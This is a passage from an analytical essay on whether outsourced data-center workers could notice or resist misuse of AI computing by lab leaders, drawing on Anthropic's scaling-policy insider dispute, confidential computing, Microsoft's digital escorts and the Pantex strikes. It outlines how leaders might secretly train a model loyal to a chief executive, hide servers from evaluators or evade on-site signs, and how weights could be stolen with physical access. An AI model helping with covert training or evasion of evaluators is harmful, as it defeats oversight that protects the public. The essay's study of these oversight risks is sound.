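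Stock ties an employee's interests to the company's value, not necessarily to its chief executive. An engineer who thinks an abuse will ruin the company has a financial reason to stop it. But exposing the abuse could lower the share price immediately, while staying silent may not lower it for years, so on balance stock probably gives employees more reason to stay silent.

A sense of mission can also strengthen or weaken loyalty to leaders. Many people join labs because they believe that advanced AI will be enormously important and want it to go well. They may trust leaders who share that belief and excuse a lot for its sake, or they may turn on leaders who appear to have abandoned it. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how it was handling safety. When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, they were defending a chief executive many of them admired, but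 his removal had also put a sale of employee stock in doubt, and it is impossible to say how much each motive counted.

Guard companies also have mission statements. Securitas' *Annual Report 2025* gives the company's purpose as "We help make your world a safer place" and describes it as a reminder to every employee that the work is meaningful. A guard may sincerely believe that, but it would give him little reason to object to anything a lab did with its models, because he can make a building safer whatever its computers are used for.

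### Would an outsider refuse more readily?

One argument says yes:

1. Leaders who give an improper order rely on more than the contract. They rely on trust, friendship, stock and hopes of promotion.
2. Outsourced operators have few such ties to the lab's leaders.
3. A person with fewer ties to a leader gives up less by refusing and is less tempted to make excuses for him.
4. So outsourced operators will refuse more readily than the lab's own staff.

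The opposite argument starts from what makes anyone refuse:

1. People turn down paid work only when something matters more to them than the pay, such as a mission or a duty to the public.
2. Outsourced operators never signed up to the lab's mission, and nobody hired them to protect the public from the lab.
3. Their wages do not depend on whether the lab's leaders behave well. If a lab replaced all its researchers with AI, a technician who came to work the next day would still earn the same.
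4. So outsourced operators will go on doing what somebody pays them to do.

The second premise of each argument is too strong. Contract workers often become attached to a client, so a lab that treats its technicians well may get some of the trust that is missing according to the first argument. The second argument leaves out a person's conscience and trade. A technician can care about the public without being assigned to protect it, and nobody who makes this argument has evidence that she cares less than an engineer does.

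The first argument is about reasons to obey and the second is about reasons to refuse, and outsourcing may weaken both. Suppose an operator refuses an order when her reasons to refuse outweigh her reasons to obey. Moving her job outside the lab removes stock and personal trust as reasons to obey, and the mission as a reason to refuse. Whether she becomes more likely to refuse depends on which loss is larger, and that will vary with the order she is given.

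If the order is to disable a fire alarm, *R* comes mostly from safety rules and the law. The technician has at least as much *R* as any engineer and a smaller *O*, so she is more likely to refuse. If the order is to help train a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive, much of an engineer's *R* comes from knowing and caring what the model is for. A technician who replaces a power supply in the same cluster may not recognize that anything is wrong, and may have no *R* even if she does. The first argument is therefore stronger for orders that break a rule of the worker's own trade, and the second for abuses that only the lab's own people would recognize as a betrayal.

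### Foreign guards and the Wagner mutiny

Rulers have long had to ask a version of this question about their own bodyguards. In 988 the Byzantine emperor Basil II, facing a revolt by his own generals, took in about 6,000 warriors from Kyiv. They became the core of the Varangian Guard, which protected emperors for centuries. Emperors valued such men because they had no relatives or political allies in the capital, and so no obvious reason to join a plot.

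In Paris on August 10, 1792, a crowd attacked the palace of Louis XVI. Many of the French National Guardsmen who were supposed to defend it joined the attackers. The king's Swiss Guards kept fighting, and about 600 of them died. This supports the second argument, because the men who refused to fire on the population had ties to it and the men who obeyed did not.

But outsiders could also be dangerous to the person who paid them. In the 830s the caliph al-Mu'tasim built up an army of Turkish soldiers, many of whom he had bought as slaves, to free himself from local factions. Turkish officers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, in 861. Eight years later Turkish troops deposed another caliph, who could not pay them, and neither the murder nor the deposition did much for the caliphs' subjects.

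Outsourced operators can side with the person who employs them against the client that funds the work, as the Wagner Group's fighters did in 2023. Wagner was a Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin later said the state had fully funded it. In June 2023 the defense ministry demanded that Wagner's fighters sign contracts with the ministry by July 1. Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, and on June 23 and 24 thousands of his men followed him in seizing a military headquarters in the city of Rostov-on-Don and sending a column toward Moscow. They turned back within about a day, after Prigozhin made a deal.

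If a host firm and a lab were in a dispute, technicians would probably follow the host firm too, even though the lab's money ultimately pays their wages. A supplier's revolt is also not always a check on its client. When Prigozhin mutinied, he accused the military leadership of lying about the war, but he was also trying to save his company.

The armed cases apply only partly to technicians. Soldiers can take power for themselves, while technicians can at most stop the machines or damage them. The foreign guards were strangers to the people the ruler might order them to fight, and often depended on him for their safety, whereas outsourced operators are strangers to the lab but usually not to the public. Oracle wanted its technicians at Abilene to live within 50 miles of the site, so they have families and neighbors there and would live with the consequences of an abuse. The traveling crews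 whom Fluidstack puts up in hotels are a little more like foreign guards, although they can go home. Historians also record mutinies and last stands much more often than uneventful service, so such cases can show that something is possible but not how common it is.

### The same order to three people

Suppose a lab has promised outside evaluators a complete list of its computers. Its chief executive then orders forty servers installed in a locked cage at a hosted site and left off every record. The order reaches a lab engineer, a host-firm technician and an agency guard, and all three can see that it is improper. No experiment has tested this case, so the analysis that follows is a judgment from the evidence above.

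The engineer has to keep the servers out of the lab's monitoring system. She will lose stock if she leaves this year, and she likes the chief executive. But she also joined the lab because of its safety promises, and she understands exactly what the evaluators would be missing. She probably argues with her manager first. If he persuades her that the secrecy protects the mission, she may become a very capable accomplice. If he doesn't, she may be the only one of the three who can explain to a regulator why forty missing servers matter.

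The technician has been told to mount the servers without scanning their serial numbers. She has no stock in the lab and has met its site lead twice. The missing scan bothers her because her own firm would blame her if a server disappeared. She asks her supervisor to put the instruction in writing. If he refuses, she leaves the servers on the pallet, whatever the lab wants. If he signs, she very likely installs them, since she has her employer's permission and sees no danger to anyone.

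The guard has to let the truck in without logging it. He started four months ago and does not expect to stay long. His post's rules require him to log every delivery, so he phones his agency, and if a manager there tells him to open the gate, he opens it. He has little reason to risk even a modest job over a log entry. He also feels no loyalty to the lab that would stop him from mentioning the unusual delivery to colleagues at his next post.

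## What outsourced operators can see and what they can understand

The engineer, the technician and the guard in the last example could all see that their order was improper. A real abuse would rarely be that obvious from a loading dock. Whether an outsourced operator would recognize one depends on four things that are easy to confuse:

- Physical access means being able to reach and touch a machine.
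- Logical access means being able to log in to a machine or read its data.
- Authorized access means having the data owner's permission to read or use the data.
- Understanding means knowing what people are using the machine for, well enough to judge it.

Suppose a server fails at a hosted site. The lab's software moves the work to other machines and opens a repair ticket, which gives the technician a rack number, a slot and a part number. She replaces the server with a spare, reconnects the cables and waits for a green light. The spare then loads its software over the network. She has physical access to a very expensive machine for twenty minutes, but she has no password for it and no permission from the lab to look at its data. She also can't tell whether the failed server was answering customers' questions or training a new model, because the repair is the same in both cases.

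A lab researcher may have the logical access and understanding that the technician lacks, but no physical access, since he can run experiments for years on machines in a building he has never visited. Security debates are mostly about physical and logical access, because a thief could use either. The technician's value as a check on leadership depends more on what she understands.

### Are host-firm staff insiders?

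Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Part of it covers the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Version 2.2, from May 2025, committed Anthropic to protecting the weights of its more capable models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams and its own employees, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

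Most of that exception was new, since before May 14 it had covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and said in the policy's changelog that the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. About a week later, it announced that the protections were in force.

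In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) goes as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that must include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their staff are not Anthropic's insiders. Nor do the three companies fit a separate exception for about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.
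2. All three offer Claude, and Amazon and Google do so in many regions. Copies of its weights are therefore probably in many ordinary data centers.
3. Anthropic probably has no cameras there and no reliable way to verify who has touched which machine.
4. A senior executive at one of these hosts could therefore give a team almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had itself published a report on what would make this harder, and most of those measures were not standard practice in data centers.
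6. So Anthropic was probably in violation of its own policy.

Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific written promise and did not seem to be keeping it. He didn't think the company's choice was especially reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends the same protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the ones Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update addressed the concern.

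Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because of that update. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. He also found it natural to count people with authorized access as insiders wherever they work, citing the definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors and repair people who hold a badge.

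Under that definition, the technician with the spare server is an insider. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He added that if the broad reading exempts executives at a host as insiders, Anthropic could send its weights to the chief executive of a competing company without breaking its policy. A RAND Corporation report on securing model weights gives his reading some support, since nearly all its passages about insider threats mention only employees.

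Karnofsky then clarified that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, though even after asking around he was not sure why the policy referred to access to *systems*. He later said that the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist included employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights, which would include the technician. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. Habryka thought such protection unlikely, and the exchange ended there.

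Within one conversation, well-informed people described the technician first as a possible insider and then as a possible outside attacker. Their estimates of how many people were involved also varied widely, largely because they were counting different groups.

| Estimate | People counted | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 3,000 | Everyone with access to systems that process model weights, including host-firm staff | Habryka, on his first understanding of Karnofsky's definition |
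| 50 to 100 | People whom readers of the policy assumed the exception covered | Habryka, after asking others |
| Fewer at partner companies than at Anthropic | People with authorized access to the weights | Karnofsky |
| Hundreds, or perhaps only tens | People with both the opportunity and a motive to obtain the weights | Habryka, later in the exchange |

A technician who replaces servers would be in the group of 2,000 to 3,000 but almost certainly not in Karnofsky's. Neither man had a published staff list to work from.

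### What Anthropic's policy covers now

Habryka suggested that the policy make an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, use a different word for the people it excludes, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the current version, 3.4, does not define "insider" or mention staff at host firms.

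The disputed wording remained in a risk report that accompanied the new policy (a newer report followed in August). There, Anthropic again excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and conceded that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. The report lists ten notable controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network. These controls mostly restrict logical access. None governs who may touch a server, although Anthropic counts physical attacks among the threats it considers and redacted some details.

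Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to addressing outsourced operators in a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Once AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, the policy recommends that a developer be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees and "other insiders" with the greatest access could do little more to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need controls on contractors and on employees, including the chief executive.

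*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met that threshold, judging by the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. The word "contractors" may well include a vendor's technicians. But the recommended controls are meant to stop people from misusing models, and a technician who can't log in has little chance to do that. The same controls could matter a great deal for restraining a chief executive, but whoever enforces them will need to know what the models are doing, and an outsourced technician seldom knows that.

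### Can a cloud company's staff read a customer's data?

Another participant in the 2025 dispute objected that Habryka had confused being near a machine with being able to read the data on it, citing Nitro, the chips and software underneath Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon says it designed Nitro for "zero operator access". No Amazon employee, however senior, has an account or a maintenance mode that opens a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm Amazon hired to review the design, found no gaps that would undermine those claims.

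Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. He also doubted that Anthropic would have published a list of needed improvements if ordinary data centers already had them.

Both could be right, because they concern different people. The claims about Nitro are mainly about an operator who uses the access her job gives her, while Habryka was thinking of a skilled team with an executive's support, plenty of time and a willingness to commit a crime. The ordinary operator matters more to whether these workers could check a lab's leadership, and Amazon's account is probably close to the truth for her. She can work beside the servers for years without being able to read anything on them. But Nitro is Amazon's own system, so the review is not evidence about Fluidstack's sites or Colossus 1.

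### How confidential computing hides data from a host

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and on its way across networks. The weak point is the moment of use, because a processor normally works on readable data, which it keeps in the server's memory. Confidential computing is a set of techniques for closing that gap. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor sets up a sealed area for the customer's program. It encrypts whatever the program stores in memory, using a key that stays inside the chip.
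2. Before the customer sends anything secret, the chip produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded into the sealed area. This step is called attestation.
3. The customer compares the statement with the software it expected. If they match, it sends the key that unlocks its data.
4. The processor unlocks the data inside the sealed area. Anybody who administers the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data.

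If a lab ran Claude-sized models this way, an administrator at the host could restart or disconnect a server but could not read the weights or a customer's conversation. If he secretly replaced the lab's software with his own, the statement would not match and the weights would stay locked.

In 2025 several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on widely used processors. Labs that rely on the technique therefore still need guards, locks and a way to track who enters the data hall.

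Even with confidential computing, the host knows how many servers it has installed, how much power they use, when they fail and roughly how much data flows in and out. Anthropic has warned investors that its hosts may learn a good deal about its business, and much of that could come from this kind of information.

### What a misuse of power might look like from the loading dock

No published study seems to have tested whether data-center workers can recognize misuse of the computers they maintain. The signs below are inferences from what their jobs let them see.

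| Sign | Who would probably see it | Misuse it could fit | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers arrive and nobody adds them to the inventory | Loading-dock staff, technicians | Leaders are hiding computers from evaluators | Equipment on loan, a test batch, slow paperwork |
| Power use jumps in a hall that should be idle | Electricians, cooling mechanics | The lab is training a model in secret | Tests before handover, work moved from another site |
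| A few named people may enter one room, without phones | Guards, technicians | Leaders are keeping a project from their own staff | A government customer, an unreleased chip, an insurer's demand |
| Executives or strangers arrive at night and skip the visitor log | Guards | Leaders want no record of a meeting | Investors, a confidential deal, an emergency repair |

Power use may be the most informative of these. When thousands of processors train one model, they tend to calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use can swing sharply and often. Power use for answering customers is more likely to rise and fall with the working day. An experienced electrician could perhaps learn to tell training from answering customers, unless batteries or software smoothed out the swings. She still wouldn't know what the model was for, because training a model that is secretly loyal to the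 chief executive could take about as much electricity as training a better customer-service assistant.

A single sign is weak evidence of abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 secretive data center projects are abuses, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of the abuses and 10% of the legitimate projects. An operator who sees the sign and suspects an abuse will be right less than 1% of the time, because the sign appears in 80 abuses and 9,990 legitimate projects. If she sees three such signs, and they are independent of one another, she will be right about 34% of the time.

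The signs will usually be related. A new government customer, for example, could bring unlisted equipment, higher power use, stricter access and unfamiliar visitors in the same month. The people who see these signs may also work for different companies and have no reason to tell each other, so each may notice one odd thing and take it no further.

Leaders who knew what operators notice could also avoid most of the signs. If they could take a few thousand processors from an existing training run for a weekend, they would not need a secret delivery. The racks would look the same, and the power bill might too. The more of a lab's computing capacity leaders can redirect through software, the fewer signs of abuse they have to leave where people on site could see them.

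An operator can learn much more from a sign that contradicts a specific promise. Suppose a lab announces that it has paused all training at one site. The people who watch the power meters could see whether demand fell. If it didn't, the lab might have given the processors to paying customers, but a regulator would at least have a precise question to ask. The forty unlisted servers in the earlier example are suspicious for the same reason, but the technician can see the problem only if she knows what the lab promised.

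Labs mostly explain their commitments to their own employees. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to other staff with regular clearance. Before July 2026, the policy required it to share the full reports with all of those staff. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The policy doesn't require sharing either version with a host's technicians, who presumably see whatever the public sees. For almost no cost, a one-page notice in the break room could list the lab's public promises about the site and name an outside contact. The notice would help only if technicians could safely use the contact, which depends on their contracts and the law.

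### Microsoft's digital escorts

A case that ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, exposed in July 2025 suggests that better access would not solve the problem, because the workers saw every command and still could not judge the work.

Microsoft provides cloud services to the US Defense Department, which requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft also wanted help from engineers in other countries, including China, so it put "digital escorts" between those engineers and the system. The escorts were workers in the United States with security clearances, and contractors supplied many of them.

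One of those contractors, the staffing firm Insight Global, advertised for an escort in January 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance from the Defense Department, while technical skills were merely desirable. ProPublica found that some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience.

An engineer abroad described a job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and supplied the commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. An Insight Global employee told ProPublica that the firm's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these interactions a month. One escort said they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell. A former Microsoft engineer said that if a file was named as a routine repair but contained harmful commands, the escort would have no idea.

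Microsoft at first defended the arrangement, saying that escorts received training in protecting sensitive data and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. Days after the story appeared, it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud systems. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had ended the practice, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, and ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. ProPublica did not report any confirmed case of harm by the engineers.

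The escorts were better placed to prevent harm than a technician in a data hall. They had logical access and official permission, their job was to watch for harm, and they could stop a command by declining to paste it. But their employers had chosen them for their clearances, and the engineers they watched knew far more than they did. An escort who can't tell a harmful command from a useful one can only refuse at random or refuse everything, and Microsoft needed the work done. A lab could set up something similar and call it human oversight. It might station a contractor beside every sensitive operation, with a checklist and the authority to object, and still have nobody there who knew what to object to.

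The escorts did understand that they could not do the job. A former Insight Global contractor warned a Defense Department hotline and members of Congress about the arrangement in 2024, and current workers later talked to ProPublica. Outsourced operators at a lab might be useful in the same way. A technician can't audit a model, but she may know that the person who signs the audit form never enters the room, or that a camera in one aisle has been off since spring.

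AI could help with the rest. An escort today could paste an unfamiliar script into a chatbot and often get a good explanation of what it does. But at a lab, the chatbot would probably be the lab's own model, and security rules would probably forbid the technician from showing anything sensitive to another company's model.

### What better security takes away

Many security measures limit what people near the machines can learn, which also leaves honest operators less able to judge the work they support. If a lab encrypts the memory of its servers, a thief at the hosting company gets nothing useful from it, and neither does an administrator who has good reason to think the lab is breaking the law. When a lab tells each vendor only what it needs for its part of the work, the vendor has less information to sell but also less to report if the lab does something wrong.

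One participant in the discussion of Habryka's post called bad cybersecurity "the poor man's auditing agreement". If a lab secretly builds a dangerous model, outsiders who steal the weights can at least examine them. The same person rightly called this a terrible solution, because whoever steals a dangerous model can also use it, and a government or company that takes one from a reckless lab may be no more careful than the lab was.

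Stronger security would barely reduce what the technician with the spare server understands, since she understood almost nothing before. The host's senior engineers would lose more. On ordinary hardware, they might be able to inspect a machine if a court ordered it or their company decided its suspicions justified it. With well-built confidential computing, they could switch the machine off but not look inside.

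Attestation might give some of that visibility to a regulator or an independent evaluator, because a chip can send its signed statement to them as well as to the lab. The evaluator could then confirm that a server is running a particular program without seeing the weights, provided that someone trustworthy had examined the program beforehand. This works only for servers the evaluator knows about, so someone would still have to count the machines in person. A technician can do that without understanding the lab's code.

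## Whether outsourced operators could refuse or stop anything

A technician who believes a lab is misusing its computers can tell somebody or stop helping. She can lawfully stop helping by declining a task, resigning, or striking with her colleagues. Whether any of these would trouble the lab's leaders depends on her leverage, meaning what the lab would lose without her.

### Scarce workers and strategic places

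*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes the power workers gain by organizing, for example in a union, from the "structural" power that comes from their place in the economy. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003) divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low or they can live without the wage. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping their own work would also stop work elsewhere, as when a strike at a factory that makes one key part can halt every plant that needs it.

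Workers who are easy to replace can still have the power to stop production. The assembly line required less skill, which made each worker easier to replace, but it also let a few people stop a whole plant. Many scholars think subcontracting has weakened this power by splitting up production. Silver is more cautious, because companies that keep little stock are more exposed when a supplier stops. She also notes that early observers expected mass production to destroy the unions, and changed their minds only after unions had succeeded in the new factories.

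In a large training run, one fault can interrupt thousands of processors. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. But software handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

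Someone still has to replace the broken parts eventually. If each of those hardware faults had permanently disabled a server with eight processors, Meta would have lost about 2% of its servers a week. The real figure would probably have been lower, since a restart fixes some faults. A lab would therefore notice the absence of its server technicians gradually, over weeks. Electricians and cooling mechanics have more leverage, because a fault in their equipment can affect a whole hall at once. But on most days they watch systems that are running properly, and a supervisor can do that for a while.

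### What OpenAI's staff had in November 2023

The best-known use of employee leverage at an AI lab came after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. By November 20, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back by November 22, and almost no one had missed a day of work.

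Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes such power to supply and demand. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers were receiving $5 million a year or more. These are an investor's impressions from early 2025, but they fit what happened at OpenAI. Without its staff, the company would still have had contracts and model weights, but nobody who knew how to improve the models.

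Outsourced operators are not scarce in this way. Experienced data-center electricians are in short supply, but there are far more than 100 of them, and a guard company can train a new guard in weeks.

OpenAI's staff also had one employer. They could reach each other through company channels over a weekend, and they sent their letter to a board that could grant what they asked for. At Abilene, the technicians, mechanics and guards may work for three or more companies. Each group could write to its own management, but no manager at Oracle or a guard company can reverse a decision by OpenAI's chief executive.

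Finally, the staff shared a grievance. They all learned of the dismissal at the same time, most of them opposed it, and it endangered a sale of their stock. Outsourced operators would notice a secret misuse of computers only as scattered oddities, if they noticed it at all. Their shared complaints are more likely to be about shifts or pay, which the lab could settle without changing what it does with its models.

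The signatories could also easily carry out their threat to leave, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Operators may share this advantage, since a good electrician can find another job quickly.

Brookings expected AI researchers to gain power as the technology advanced, but automating research is more likely to reduce that power. Automation of research does not reduce the leverage of outsourced operators, though they had less to begin with. The staff behind the 2023 letter used their leverage to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive, so the letter is not a good example of staff restraining leadership.

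### The guards who walked out of a nuclear weapons plant

Guards can have much more leverage than usual if what they protect is dangerous enough. The Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, is the only place where the United States assembles nuclear weapons. Its guards, who worked for the Department of Energy contractor BWXT Pantex, began a 44-day strike in April 2007.

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Department of Energy wanted guards at its nuclear sites to be able to fight like a small military unit. According to testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Protective Forces at the Department of Energy* (2011), the contractor at Pantex at first applied a tougher combat standard to every guard post there, which could have disqualified a sizable number of guards. The department was also trying to limit what its contractors spent on pensions. Older guards could foresee losing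 their jobs before they qualified to retire.

During the strike, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2007) reported that about 200 replacements were doing the work of 537 people. The replacements were supervisors from other nuclear sites and federal couriers who normally escort weapons on the road. They worked six 12-hour days a week after one week of training on the plant's weapons and tactics. Inspectors could not test them in a mock attack because there were too few guards to protect the plant during the exercise. The department's inspector general opened a case (2007) on an allegation that officials had failed to provide properly trained replacements.

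Even so, the plant kept its full production schedule. POGO thought this was probably because the contractor's bonuses depended on it, and urged the department to lock the weapons in their vaults until the strike ended. The strike increased risk and exhausted staff, and both problems grew with time. The department's head of security, Glenn Podonsky, told senators that he had been confident in the replacements for 10 to 12 days, but became very concerned about anything longer. At Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that had lent Pantex 15 to 20 supervisors, those who stayed behind were working more than 80 hours a week.

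The guards gained a lot. Their new agreement let some of them meet an easier standard, the department withdrew its pension policy, and Congress ordered a study of how the department managed its guards. But officials also prepared for the next strike by keeping a guide to assembling a replacement force, which they revised after each stoppage. In 2009 the head of the nuclear weapons agency wrote that the agency had shown it could manage strikes this way. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010), the study Congress had ordered, found that differences in training and equipment made it hard to send guards from one site to another. The department was already trying to make the sites' guard forces more alike, partly to cope better with stoppages. If it succeeded, each site's guards would be easier to replace.

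In August 2015 the plant's production and maintenance workers went on strike too. Nearly 1,200 of them stayed out for 39 days and kept a traditional pension for current employees, according to IAM's *Amarillo Nuclear Workers Accept Contract, End Historic Strike* (2015), a statement by one of their unions. POGO (2015) reported that one of the managers who took over their jobs nearly drove a forklift into a shelter full of disassembled weapons, and that the contractor was trying to fit months of certification into a few weeks so that it could move weapons material again. Skilled maintenance staff may be harder to replace than guards, which is a mildly encouraging sign that data-center technicians could have some leverage if they refused to work.

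Both groups that went on strike at Pantex had a union, and the guards also had security clearances and 9 to 16 weeks of basic training. Few guards at an AI data center are likely to have as much. Neither strike was about the weapons. The guards in 2007 wanted to keep their jobs until retirement, and the plant continued to assemble and dismantle warheads while they were on strike.

### A tester in Belgium who felt he could not say no

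Many contract workers have nothing like the Pantex guards' protection, as *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) shows. In March 2026, a Romanian electrical tester named Sandu was finishing an almost ten-hour shift at a Google data center under construction in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, when a manager asked for two more tests. Sandu worked there through a Dutch recruitment agency on a week-by-week contract, and the main electrical subcontractor was an Irish company.

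He told the reporters, "People have been fired after saying no." He went ahead without fetching his protective suit, which was locked in another room. He says the managers had confirmed that the power was off, but the lines were live on the second test. The blast burned 12% of his body, and doctors kept him in an induced coma for five days.

Belgium's labor inspectorate closed its investigation in October and found no wrongdoing, though Sandu says it never interviewed him. Sandu's agency disputes the reporters' account, and Google says its contracts require suppliers to provide safe conditions. Sandu's claim about firings is one man's testimony, and builders often have shorter contracts than the people who later run a site. But he had strong reasons to refuse, including his own safety, and still thought he would lose the job if he did. Someone in his position is unlikely to refuse work because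 of what a server will be used for. His agency could also let him go without dismissing him, by not renewing his contract at the end of the week.

### Five sites and one walkout

A walkout by a whole workforce is harder to ignore. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's computing is split equally among five sites. A site stops when its operators leave and recovers in proportion to the number replaced. Each day, the lab can find enough replacements to fill one-tenth of a site's workforce.

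If one site's workforce walks out, the site takes ten days to return to normal. It runs at half capacity on average during that time, so it loses five days of its own output, which equals one day of the lab's total computing.

Now suppose one contractor staffs all five sites and everyone walks out. If each site can find replacements as fast as before, the loss is five times as large. But the sites may have to share one pool of replacements, in which case restaffing them would take 50 days and the lab would lose 25 days of its total computing.

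| Walkout | Computing lost at the start | Days to recover | Total loss, in days of the lab's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| All five, separate pools of replacements | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| All five, one shared pool | 100% | 50 | 25 |

With a shared pool of replacements, five times as many strikers cause 25 times the loss, because more work stops and each gap takes longer to fill. Pantex covered its 2007 strike by borrowing supervisors from sites that were still working, which would be impossible if all the sites stopped together. A lab can therefore limit its operators' leverage by using several contractors, as many labs already do for ordinary business reasons.

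Even workers who share one contractor can't walk out together unless they are free to stop work at the same time. The Department of Energy's guards had separate agreements at each site. Union officials warned GAO that guards at three large sites might strike when their agreements expired in 2012. The three agreements did come up for renewal within about six months of one another, but Pantex settled peacefully. ExchangeMonitor's *Pantex Guards Union Approves New CBA* (2014) says a weak economy had forced guards' unions to lower their expectations.

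The example exaggerates how quickly the lab would lose computing capacity. Supervisors would probably keep the power and cooling running, and servers fail gradually. If 2% failed each week, a ten-day strike by server technicians at one site would leave about 3% of that site's servers out of service, or 0.6% of the lab's.

It also leaves out what leaders would do with the computing they still had. If a secret project needed a tenth of the lab's total, a walkout at one site would not disrupt it, because leaders could give the project priority and let paying customers wait. Even in the worst case in the table, a tenth of the computing is back after five days. The strikers' leverage would come almost entirely from lost revenue, so it might persuade leaders who care about the business but have little effect on those who value the project more.

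### What US labor law lets them do

American employees of private companies can strike with or without a union, and the law protects them when they act together over pay, safety or other conditions of work. But an employer may hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay, and the strikers then return only as jobs open up. Strikers are entitled to their jobs back if the employer's violation of labor law caused the strike. This may be one reason the guards' union at Pantex filed a charge of bad-faith bargaining (2007) within days of walking out. The contractor filed the same charge against the union (2007) two weeks later.

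Informal refusal is riskier than a formal strike. Associated Press (2014) reported that the Pantex contractor fired 11 guards who had called in sick on the night of a drill. The contractor called this an illegal "sickout", which the guards' union denied.

A person who refuses alone has some protection if the order is criminal. In 1985 the Texas Supreme Court sided with a deckhand who said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump his boat's bilge water into the sea, which was illegal. Since that ruling, Texas workers can sue if they were fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. It is hard to prove that this was the sole reason, and an order to install servers for a secret AI project might not be criminal.

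Since 1947, federal law has barred the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, from certifying a union for guards if that union also admits other workers or belongs to a federation that does. Congress worried about where guards' loyalty would lie if their fellow union members went on strike. An employer can still recognize a mixed union voluntarily, but few have a reason to, so the guards and technicians at a data center will normally have separate unions, if they have any. At Pantex, production continued during the guards' strike in 2007, and the guards did not join the production workers' strike in 2015.

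The law is stricter still when a union pressures its employer's client. A union of agency guards may picket the agency, including at the lab's site, but the site's owner can set aside a separate gate for the agency's workers and usually confine the pickets to it. The union may not picket or call a strike to force the lab to drop the agency, though it may hand out leaflets asking the public to complain. The lab loses much of this protection if it takes over the strikers' work or controls the workers so closely that it counts as their employer too.

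In the closest precedent for a strike of conscience, the union lost. In 1980 the American longshoremen's union told its members not to handle Soviet cargo, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The union wanted nothing from the shipping companies, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1982 that the boycott was illegal because it hurt businesses that had no part in the dispute. A technicians' union that told its members to stop servicing one lab's machines, because of what the lab was doing with them, would probably lose for the same reason. The ban applies to unions, so a technician who resigns does not break it. But technicians who went on strike over a lab's conduct, rather than over working conditions, would probably have no protection against dismissal.

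Rhomberg argues in *The Return of Judicial Repression* that rules like these have undermined the right to strike so much that the strike has "virtually disappeared from American life". Strikes have become somewhat more common since, but the rules on guards and clients have not changed.

### Will a shortage of technicians last?

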